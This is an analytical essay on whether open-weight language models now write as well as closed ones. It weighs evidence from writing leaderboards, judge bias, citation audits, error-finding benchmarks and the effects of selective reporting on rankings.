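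People who say that open-weight models write as well as closed ones usually wouldn't mind if the open-weight models were better, so only the lower end of the range matters for their claim. Statisticians call this non-inferiority, and it is somewhat easier to prove. With a margin of 5 points, an 80% chance of success takes about 785 comparisons instead of 1,050. In the security test, Kimi K3 is at most 0.042 behind GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the lower end of the range.

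### One story test, two ways of scoring

Mazur has published results under both rubric scoring and pairwise comparison, and the gap between open-weight and closed models looks much larger under pairwise comparison. In *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, which used marks out of ten, the open-weight Kimi K2-0905 came fifth with 8.331, and the leader had 8.511. The difference of 0.18 is less than 2% of the scale, and a reader could easily take it for parity. After the switch to pairwise ratings in April 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, had an expected win rate of 60% against the pool, and GPT-5.4 led with 92%.

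The table of marks was already online in December 2025, before the release of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, so the models changed along with the scoring. Pairwise comparison may have exposed a gap that the marks had hidden, or the closed leader may have improved more than Kimi did. Deciding between these explanations would require marks and ratings for the same models.

The marks could, however, be consistent with a large gap. How often a model wins depends on how its average lead compares with the variation from one story to the next. Suppose that two models' marks on the same brief differ by 0.18 on average, and that the difference varies from brief to brief along a bell curve. The better model then wins this often:

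| Standard deviation of the difference | Share of briefs won by the better model |
|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 57% |

Two averages don't show this variation, so a gap of 0.18 could mean near-equality or a clear lead. Marks may also vary less than the stories do. According to Epoch AI, the rubric in the August 2025 version of the test has 16 questions. Some cover plot, character and originality, and others cover how well the story uses each of ten required elements, such as an object and a setting. Most current models can probably work an object into a story, so their marks on those questions would be close together.

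GPT-5.4's win rate of 92% and Kimi K2.5's of 60% are against the whole pool, not each other. If the pool were a single average opponent, the Elo formula would put GPT-5.4 about 350 points ahead of Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5.4 would win 88% of their direct comparisons. The real figure is probably higher, since both models beat the weakest entries nearly every time. Mazur estimated the uncertainty in the ratings by resampling both stories and judges, and the ranges for the two models are far apart.

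The test covers only very short fiction, so neither set of results is much evidence of whether a model can sustain a plot over eight chapters.

### Equal averages and unequal best models

Closed models hold the first seven places in Mazur's table, but they also hold the last, where a beta version of Grok 4.20 has an expected win rate of 2%. An average over all the closed models would therefore not describe either GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.20 well.

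An audit of invented citations shows how misleading such averages can be. Citations are only one part of a report, but software can check them. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and received 69,557 citations. A program looked each one up in three databases of published work and scored the best match from 0 to 100, based mostly on how similar the titles were and partly on the authors and year. A citation counted as invented if its best match scored below 80.

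By this measure, the five open-weight models invented 41.3% of their citations and the five closed models 42.3%. Naser concludes that whether a model's weights are public is almost no help in predicting how accurate its citations are. But the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.1, invented 28.9%, and the best closed model, GPT-5-mini, invented 11.4%. A researcher who could choose any of the ten would have good reason to choose GPT-5-mini.

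The averages depend on how the models are weighted. Naser's figures pool all the citations in each group, so a model that gives more citations counts for more. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the two lowest rates but gave fewer than half as many citations as most of the others. If every model counts equally, the averages are 41.5% for the open-weight group and 37.1% for the closed one, which makes the closed group four points better instead of one point worse.

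Naser also reports results under a looser rule that accepts any match scoring at least 65. The table compares the two rules, using averages calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Citations counted as invented | Open-weight | Closed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict rule, all citations pooled | 41.3% | 42.3% |
| Strict rule, average of the five models | 41.5% | 37.1% |
| Strict rule, best model | 28.9% | 11.4% |
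| Looser rule, all citations pooled | 16.9% | 18.0% |
| Looser rule, average of the five models | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Looser rule, best model | 11.8% | 9.3% |

With the looser rule, the gap between the best models shrinks from 17.5 points to 2.5, and Llama 4 Maverick replaces DeepSeek V3.1 as the best open-weight model. The looser rule probably measures invention more accurately, because the strict rule seems to count many real papers with slightly garbled details as inventions. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were genuine. GPT-5-mini's large lead under the strict rule may therefore come mostly from copying details correctly. Errors in details also matter in a report, but they are less serious than made-up sources.

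A group's average also depends on which models are in it. All five closed models in the audit were small or cheap versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Claude Haiku, while the open-weight group included large models such as DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5. Naser acknowledges that the groups were balanced by number, not ability, and that other models might have given a different result. The same problem affects any leaderboard. If Alibaba released the weights of another very small Qwen model, the average for open-weight models would probably fall, even though the existing models hadn't become worse.

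Averages can be useful, for example in predicting how a rule covering all open-weight models would affect their users. But someone choosing one model to write a novel needs to know how the best available models compare.

### A lag measured in days

Many comparisons of open-weight and closed models report a lag instead of a difference in scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days since that date.

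On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. It has risen to 93 because 29 days have passed, and it will keep rising by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag doesn't measure how much closed models improve in the meantime. If a company released a closed model tomorrow that was twice as good as Fable 5.2, Kimi's lag would still grow by one day.

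A small difference in score can also change the lag by months, because closed models improve in steps. Suppose the best closed model's score rises to 320 in June and to 350 in September. In December, an open-weight model that scores 320 is six months behind, and one that scores 321 is three months behind. Rerunning the tests might erase that one-point difference.

Raschka used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. Its *AI Trends* page describes the index as an estimate from item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The index can therefore place models on one scale even if they took different tests, but the choice of tests still determines what kind of ability it measures. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists tests of coding, science, factual knowledge and office work,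 among others, but none of fiction.

AA-Briefcase is the evaluation closest to long-form writing. In it, an agent works through business projects with thousands of source files and submits documents. LLM judges compare the submissions for depth of analysis and professional presentation, and other checks test whether the agent completed the task. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the company's other main index, the Intelligence Index, so a model's documents could improve considerably with little effect on its total score. Its score could also rise because it writes better code, even if its prose stays the same.

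The gap between the best closed and open-weight models can change when the tests change. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index in October, the gap grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight before anyone could download it. Among models whose weights were already available, the best scored 32, which was 26 points below the leader's 58.

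Lags vary just as much between tests, so the lag on a general index is a poor guide to the lag in any one skill. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post from the AI company Doubleword, Dborin (2026) calculated the lags in June for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. On the Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. For the same date, Raschka found a lag of 93 days with the Progress Index. The average lag over all 18 had stayed at just under five months. Open-weight models had caught up fastest in coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, but had slipped slightly further behind on most of the other measures.

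Mazur's April 2026 ratings give a rough estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in short fiction. Kimi K2.5 ranked below Mistral Medium, whose version number, 2508, dates it to August 2025. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi K2.5's level about eight months before the ratings came out, and perhaps earlier, because the table leaves out most older closed models. The estimate depends heavily on Mistral Medium's rating, and the same judges gave that model a 70% win rate against the pool, compared with 40% for Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. If they overrated Mistral Medium, the lag could be much shorter, because the next closed model above Kimi K2.5 in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out in 2026, after Kimi K2.5.

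## Does reported parity show that open models write as well?

General indexes contain little prose, so evidence for parity in writing has to come from tests in which a person or a model read the texts. Open-weight models have come first in several of these tests since 2025. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the most striking result.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

Each row of this table uses its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row.

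| Date | Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | WritingBench | DeepSeek-R1, 8.55 | Qwen-Max, 8.37 | A small Qwen model |
| 2026 | WebNovelBench | Qwen3-235B, 99.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 99.0 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| July 2026 | EQ-Bench Creative Writing | Kimi K3, 2377 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2143 | A Claude model |
| July 2026 | EQ-Bench Longform | None in the top three | Claude Fable 5, 83.0 | An LLM judge |
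| August 2026 | Hemingway-bench | Kimi K3, 1066 | Claude Fable 5, 1118 | Professional writers |
| November 2026 | Arena, creative writing | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 1451 | Claude Fable 5.2, 1525 | Visitors to the site |

Closed models led EQ-Bench Creative Writing in April 2026. EVY's *The best AI models for copywriting* (2026), a writing service's compilation of other leaderboards, listed Claude Opus 4.7 with a rating of 2,216. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, and before the end of the month it led GPT-5.6 Sol by 234 points and Claude Fable 5 by 286, according to Peyton's newsletter for marketers, *The New #1 Writing Model Comes With an Asterisk*.

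Peyton took these figures from EVY's list, and they don't quite match the April ones. Opus 4.7's April rating would have put it second in July, but GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 2,143. Either the ratings changed as new models joined the pool or the July list left Opus 4.7 out. Kimi K3 also came first on EVY's copywriting list, but EVY sorts that list mainly by the EQ-Bench score, so Peyton doesn't count that result as independent confirmation.

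Kimi K3 also ranked first on an in-house script-writing leaderboard kept by Louis-François Bouchard, who makes educational videos about AI. That result is weak evidence unless we know who judged the scripts and how many there were.

Human voters have rated open-weight models less favorably. In the November 22 creative-writing ratings from Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, Claude and Gemini models held fourteen of the top fifteen places and Meta's Muse Wonder held the other. The fifteenth-place model scored 1,482, while the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 1,451 and 1,446. The best Chinese open-weight model was between 43 and 74 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5.2 would win 56% to 60% of comparisons between the two. Closed models also held all of the top ten places in the ratings Arena published on March 3.

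In October, the model-comparison service Fronset reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3, tied with the closed Grok 4.7 on analytical writing that has to keep its references intact. Fronset sells a service that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model, so it has a commercial interest in finding ties.

Moonshot's own claims for Kimi K3 were more modest than the EQ-Bench result. Willison (2026), in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, reports that on the company's general benchmarks the model was mostly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mozilla, which argues that open models have caught up on capability and price, also reports that Moonshot concedes a remaining gap in conversational polish.

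### The argument for parity

Someone who concludes from results like these that open-weight models write long texts as well as closed ones has to accept five premises:

1. The judge tracks the quality that readers care about.
2. The judge's errors favour neither group.
3. The test could have detected a gap large enough to matter.
4. The prompts represent long-form work.
5. The model tested is the one that users get.

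Kimi K3's result on EQ-Bench is a good test of the argument because the model came out well ahead. If all five premises held for that result, it would establish more than parity.

### The judge and the readers

In tests by Fein and colleagues, the best untrained judge agreed with Reddit voters on 73% of story pairs. If the EQ-Bench judge is about as accurate and its errors are random, readers' preference for Kimi K3 over Claude Fable 5 should be even stronger than the 286-point gap suggests.

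Professional writers ranked the two models in the opposite order on Hemingway-bench. Random errors wouldn't turn a lead for Fable 5 into a large lead for Kimi K3, so the EQ-Bench judge must have responded to different qualities than the professionals did, or judged different kinds of writing.

Both explanations are plausible. Surge AI found that the judge rewarded an earlier Kimi model's ornate prose, which experts disliked. The texts also differed, since EQ-Bench compares the openings of creative pieces and Hemingway-bench includes everyday writing such as emails. Kimi K3 could be the better model for a short comic scene and still be worse at emails.

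Peyton notes that rankings from human votes differ from the EQ-Bench judge's. In November, Arena's voters ranked Fable 5 sixth and placed no Kimi model in the top fifteen. A defender of EQ-Bench could still reply that professional writers aren't the readers most people write for, but that reply is weaker if ordinary readers disagree with the judge too.

A direct test would have people compare the two models' answers to EQ-Bench's 32 prompts, both at full length and shortened. The disagreement with the professionals would come from the prompts if readers preferred Kimi K3's answers, and from the judge if they preferred Fable 5's.

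### Which way the errors lean

Peyton's other caveat about Kimi K3's first place is that a Claude model was the judge. But any self-preference would have helped Claude Fable 5, which came third. If the judge gave Claude models the average family bonus that Awuni and colleagues measured, about 47 Elo points, a neutral judge would have put Kimi K3 further ahead of Fable 5. Such a bias would make that lead more credible, but it has no obvious bearing on Kimi K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

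Preference leakage from Claude to Kimi K3 is harder to rule out because the downloadable weights don't include a record of what Moonshot trained the model on.

The K2-Horizon models are fully open, meaning that the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released their training data and code along with the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the team mainly used Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate data for the fine-tuning stage. Anyone judging K2-Horizon's writing therefore knows to avoid Kimi and DeepSeek judges. Only Moonshot has the information needed to identify which judges to avoid for Kimi K3.

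A second judge from an unrelated company would test for some of this. When Rajendhran and colleagues replaced the judge whose scores were used to train POLARIS-9B, the model kept 77% of its lead over its untrained version. If Kimi K3 kept a similar share of its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still be about 180 points ahead. Human readers would still have to check for preferences that the judges share.

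### Ties and the size of the test

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a lead of 234 points, so the third premise matters less for Kimi K3's win than for claims of a tie. In Fronset's October results, GLM-5.3 Flash scored 9.22 ± 0.20 out of ten and Grok 4.7 scored 9.19 ± 0.21. If these are independent 95% margins, the margin on the difference is 0.29, so GLM-5.3 Flash could be anywhere from 0.26 points behind Grok 4.7 to 0.32 ahead. The largest deficit in that range is about a quarter of the 1.15 points that separated the leader from the median model on this task in November. This would be respectable evidence of parity on one task if Fronset had decided beforehand to count a deficit of up to 0.3 points as parity.

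Fronset's looser rule counts any overlap between score ranges as a tie, so it puts Claude Opus 5.5 (8.64 ± 0.39) and Qwen 3.7 Plus (8.12 ± 0.27) in the same band. But their scores differ by 0.52 and the margin on that difference is 0.47, so on the same assumptions the two models are probably not equal.

Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 were tied in October, with scores 0.09 points apart. Fronset's *Style Comes Cheap; Faithful Long-Form Writing Is Where LLMs Diverge* reports that the gap had grown to 0.42 by the end of November. The article gives no margin of error for Grok 4.7, but if it was still about 0.2, chance would not easily produce the new gap.

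A narrow margin is weak evidence of parity if the marks barely separate good writing from adequate writing. In direct comparisons on the same task, the top two answers scored within half a point of each other in 61 of 69 cases, including 17 exact ties. The models may have written almost equally well, or the marks may have been too coarse to separate them. The marks in Mazur's story test may also have been too coarse before it switched to pairwise ratings, and Epoch AI now labels its archive of the old marks "Flawed".

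### Style, sources and length

A long report has to be readable, represent its sources correctly, and stay consistent from beginning to end. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a test of style alone can't show parity in long-form work.

EQ-Bench Creative Writing mostly tests style, which matters for long work too because a good book needs good pages. But many models can now write a good page, and over 10,000 words the main difference between them may be whether they stay consistent with what they have already written.

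Fronset's November results include two tasks that it classes as style and three that require the model to stay faithful to sources.

| Task | Kind | Median mark | Leader |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Voice profiles | Style | 9.02 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 9.77 |
| Packages of titles | Style | 8.48 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 9.19 |
| Analysis that preserves references | Fidelity | 8.16 | Grok 4.7, 9.31 |
| Executive summaries of reports | Fidelity | 8.07 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.64 |
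| Claims grounded in evidence | Fidelity | 7.97 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.92 |

All five leading models are closed. Fronset suggests that fidelity is harder than style because a text can sound right in many ways, while each sentence of a summary can get the source wrong. The medians fit that explanation, but more generous marking on the style tasks would also produce them.

Success on one task is a poor guide to success on another, so how good a model looks depends on which task someone quotes. Grok 4.7 led on preserving references but came 18th on claims grounded in evidence, below the median. Kimi K3 came first of 30 on both posts that propose a hypothesis and summaries that weigh several perspectives on a decision, and third on preserving references. But it came 25th of 32 on voice profiles, the opposite of what its EQ-Bench result would suggest about its style.

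None of these results covers a full-length document. Fronset warns that it doesn't label its results by length and advises customers to test a model on a complete report before relying on it.

There is little evidence on consistency over long texts. In July, the top three models on EQ-Bench Longform, which asks for eight-chapter stories, were all closed (Claude Fable 5 with 83.0, Claude Opus 4.7 with 81.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 81.7). Kimi K3 was not among them, but it was only days old, and Peyton warns that the list may omit newer models.

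Mozilla reports a large gap on a related skill, finding several pieces of information hidden in a text of a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A million tokens is the length of several novels, though, so the gap may be much smaller at the length of a single report or novella.

### Two tests of reading

MathErrataBench, which the K2 Team introduced with its models in November 2026, tests whether models can find errors in research papers. It uses 200 mathematics preprints, most of them in numerical analysis. The team identified 717 errors, mainly from authors' corrections in later versions. Each model received a paper's source text and listed the problems it found, and GPT-5.6 Luna decided which of these matched known errors. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

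| Model | Weights | All 717 errors | 47 serious errors | 131 overclaims in the prose |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1% | 83.0% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9% | 78.7% | 36.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 51.5% | 89.4% | 42.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 48.8% | 68.1% | 38.9% |
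| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 21.6% | 53.2% | 7.6% |

The K2 Team concludes that open-weight models trail closed ones, and the best of each are 26 points apart. But nearly all of that gap is between GPT-6 Astra and the other models. GLM-5.3 was within three points of the next three closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found more of the serious errors than any of them. However, GLM-5.3 had the advantage of running at its maximum reasoning setting, while those three ran at medium.

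GPT-6 Astra's lead may also be smaller than it looks. The model listed about 15 problems per paper, while the others listed two to seven. The scoring didn't penalise false alarms, so listing more problems could raise a model's score but not lower it. The judge was also an OpenAI model, although matching a list against known errors leaves less room for a judge's preferences than scoring a story does.

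The benchmark tests reading rather than writing. A model that can't recognise an overclaim in someone else's paper may be more likely to overclaim in its own report, but the K2 Team didn't test that.

Open-weight models did better on another reading test with a similar name, ErrataBench, which measures how well a model finds and corrects errors in long samples of English. *Kimi K3 broke 90%!* (art, 2026), a post on the site of the writing tool Revise, reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to score above 90% and that it beat Claude Opus 4.8. The post recommends Kimi K3 for both writing and editing to people with the hardware to run a model themselves, but the test supports only the recommendation about editing.

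### The model on the leaderboard and the model people use

Open-weight models have an advantage on the fifth premise because anyone can download the weights and repeat the test, though this helps only if someone actually repeats it.

Meta's Llama 4 shows how a reported ranking can mislead. In April 2025 a version of this open-weight model ranked at the top of Chatbot Arena, but Meta released a different version to the public, as Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Willison quotes a later interview in which Mark Zuckerberg said that the released version "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

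Llama 4 Maverick ranked 237th on Arena's creative-writing board in November 2026. Its age explains some of the low ranking, but the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which is a few weeks older, ranked 135th. Maverick's original ranking was for a version that nobody could download, so it was not evidence of parity for open models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena leading up to the release. Arena let some companies test many variants and publish only the one they chose. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 equal variants each have a rating with a margin of ±18 points, the margin for the leader of Arena's creative-writing board in March 2026. The highest rating will be about 18 points too high on average.

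Arena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, so that companies can't just report their highest test score. If Arena collects fresh votes for the released model, the part of its score due to luck will disappear, but any tuning to voters' tastes will remain. Willison was disappointed that the reply didn't address a company's ability to try dozens of variants and quietly drop the rest.

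Singh and colleagues also found that closed models had better access to Arena's data. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the makers of closed models received about 61% of it, with OpenAI and Google getting roughly 20% each. All 83 open-weight models together received about 30%, and fully open-source models received the remaining 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in comparisons up to ten times as often as those from the research institute Ai2. Arena also removed 205 of 243 public models without announcing it, and 64% of those removed were open-weight or open-source.

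Access to the data matters because companies can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena, so familiarity with the kind of question may explain much of this gain. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had submitted open-weight models to Arena and believed Arena was showing them too rarely. This gave the researchers a stake in the findings and also led them to notice the problem.

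Kimi K3 raises a milder version of the Llama 4 problem. When it took first place on EQ-Bench, people could use it only through Moonshot's service, though the company had promised to release the weights by July 27. Willison noticed that the one-word prompt "hi" counted as 86 tokens, which suggests the service was adding about 85 tokens of hidden instructions. Moonshot has since released the weights, and the K2 Team ran them on its own servers for MathErrataBench. Repeating the EQ-Bench test with those weights would show whether the downloaded model writes as well as the hosted one.

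Few people could run Kimi K3 themselves, because its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Most users will depend on a company that hosts the model, possibly in a compressed form, or will choose a smaller open-weight model that did not get the high score.

Users also need the model to answer. GLM-5.3 Flash, Fronset's joint leader in October, returned an answer on only 52% of attempts, and Fronset left the failures out of its score. If attempts fail independently, three in a row will fail 11% of the time. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, at $0.04 a run, each answer would cost about $0.08 on average, which narrows the model's price advantage over Grok 4.7 at $0.12.

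The failures could affect the quality score too. If GLM-5.3 Flash tends to fail on harder briefs, its 9.22 comes mostly from easier ones. If the fault is in the servers, another company could fix it by hosting the same weights. Refusals cause a similar problem for closed models. A high average on the scenes a model agreed to write doesn't help a thriller writer if the model refuses every violent scene.

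### Claims that closed models lead

The claim that closed models write better depends on the same five premises. The largest body of evidence for it is Arena's creative-writing leaderboard, which uses human votes and so avoids the preferences of LLM judges. But if Arena's visitors vote as hastily as Surge AI describes, they are unlikely to read two complete novellas before voting, so the leaderboard is weak evidence about whether models stay consistent over long texts.

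Unequal access to data could have helped closed models on Arena, but it probably isn't the main reason they lead. OpenAI had the largest share of the data in the study by Singh and colleagues, yet none of its models was in the top fifteen in November 2026. Anthropic held first place, though the researchers didn't name it among the main beneficiaries of private testing.

OpenAI's results also show that closed models don't lead as a group. GPT-5.2 ranked 145th and GPT-5 ranked 163rd, both at their high reasoning settings. The open-weight models GLM-5 and Gemma 4 31B ranked 54th and 94th, and Gemma is small enough to run on some personal computers. On this board the claim holds for the best models from Anthropic and Google, but a closed model chosen at random could easily rank below a good open-weight one.

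Hemingway-bench better supports the claim's first premise because professional writers read the texts. Claude Fable 5's 52-point lead over Kimi K3 is too large to be due to chance. But Kimi K3 was level with the other models just behind Fable 5, so the result favours only one closed model.

EQ-Bench Longform has the most suitable prompts and perhaps the weakest judging. Two of its top three models in July were Claude models. If a Claude model also judges this leaderboard, self-preference might explain some of their advantage, though GPT-5.6 Sol was within 1.3 points of first place.

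Closed models also run at several reasoning settings, and users may not choose the one that was rated. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Arena at its maximum setting, which costs about $0.24 per task. The setting may make little difference for creative writing, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,489 at its high setting and 1,482 without it.

### What parity would mean for a user

If a test met all five premises and found the best open-weight model within a stated margin of the best closed one, a publisher could choose between those two models on grounds other than writing quality, at least for the kinds of text and readers tested. The finding wouldn't cover smaller open-weight models, and it might no longer hold after the next open or closed model is released.

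The strongest open-weight model may not be much cheaper for the publisher than a closed one. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same prices as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series. Artificial Analysis, as Willison quotes it, put the cost per task on its general index at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far cheaper, at about a cent per task on Arena, but it was 79 points behind the leader in creative writing. So it may be one open-weight model that writes as well as the closed ones and another that costs far less.

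Equal writing quality would also not show that open and closed models are equally safe. Two models could write equally persuasive essays even if only one of them refuses to produce disinformation. The maker of a closed model can monitor its service and cut off a user who abuses it, but stopping someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine is much harder.

Much professional writing also depends on skills that a leaderboard of finished texts doesn't measure. Peyton tried Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the weekly work of producing a newsletter, which included searching the web, analysing pages, connecting to other software and remembering earlier projects. He found that the model that wrote best wasn't the best at the whole job. Similarly, in Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla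 attributes to the tools for deploying them rather than the models' ability.
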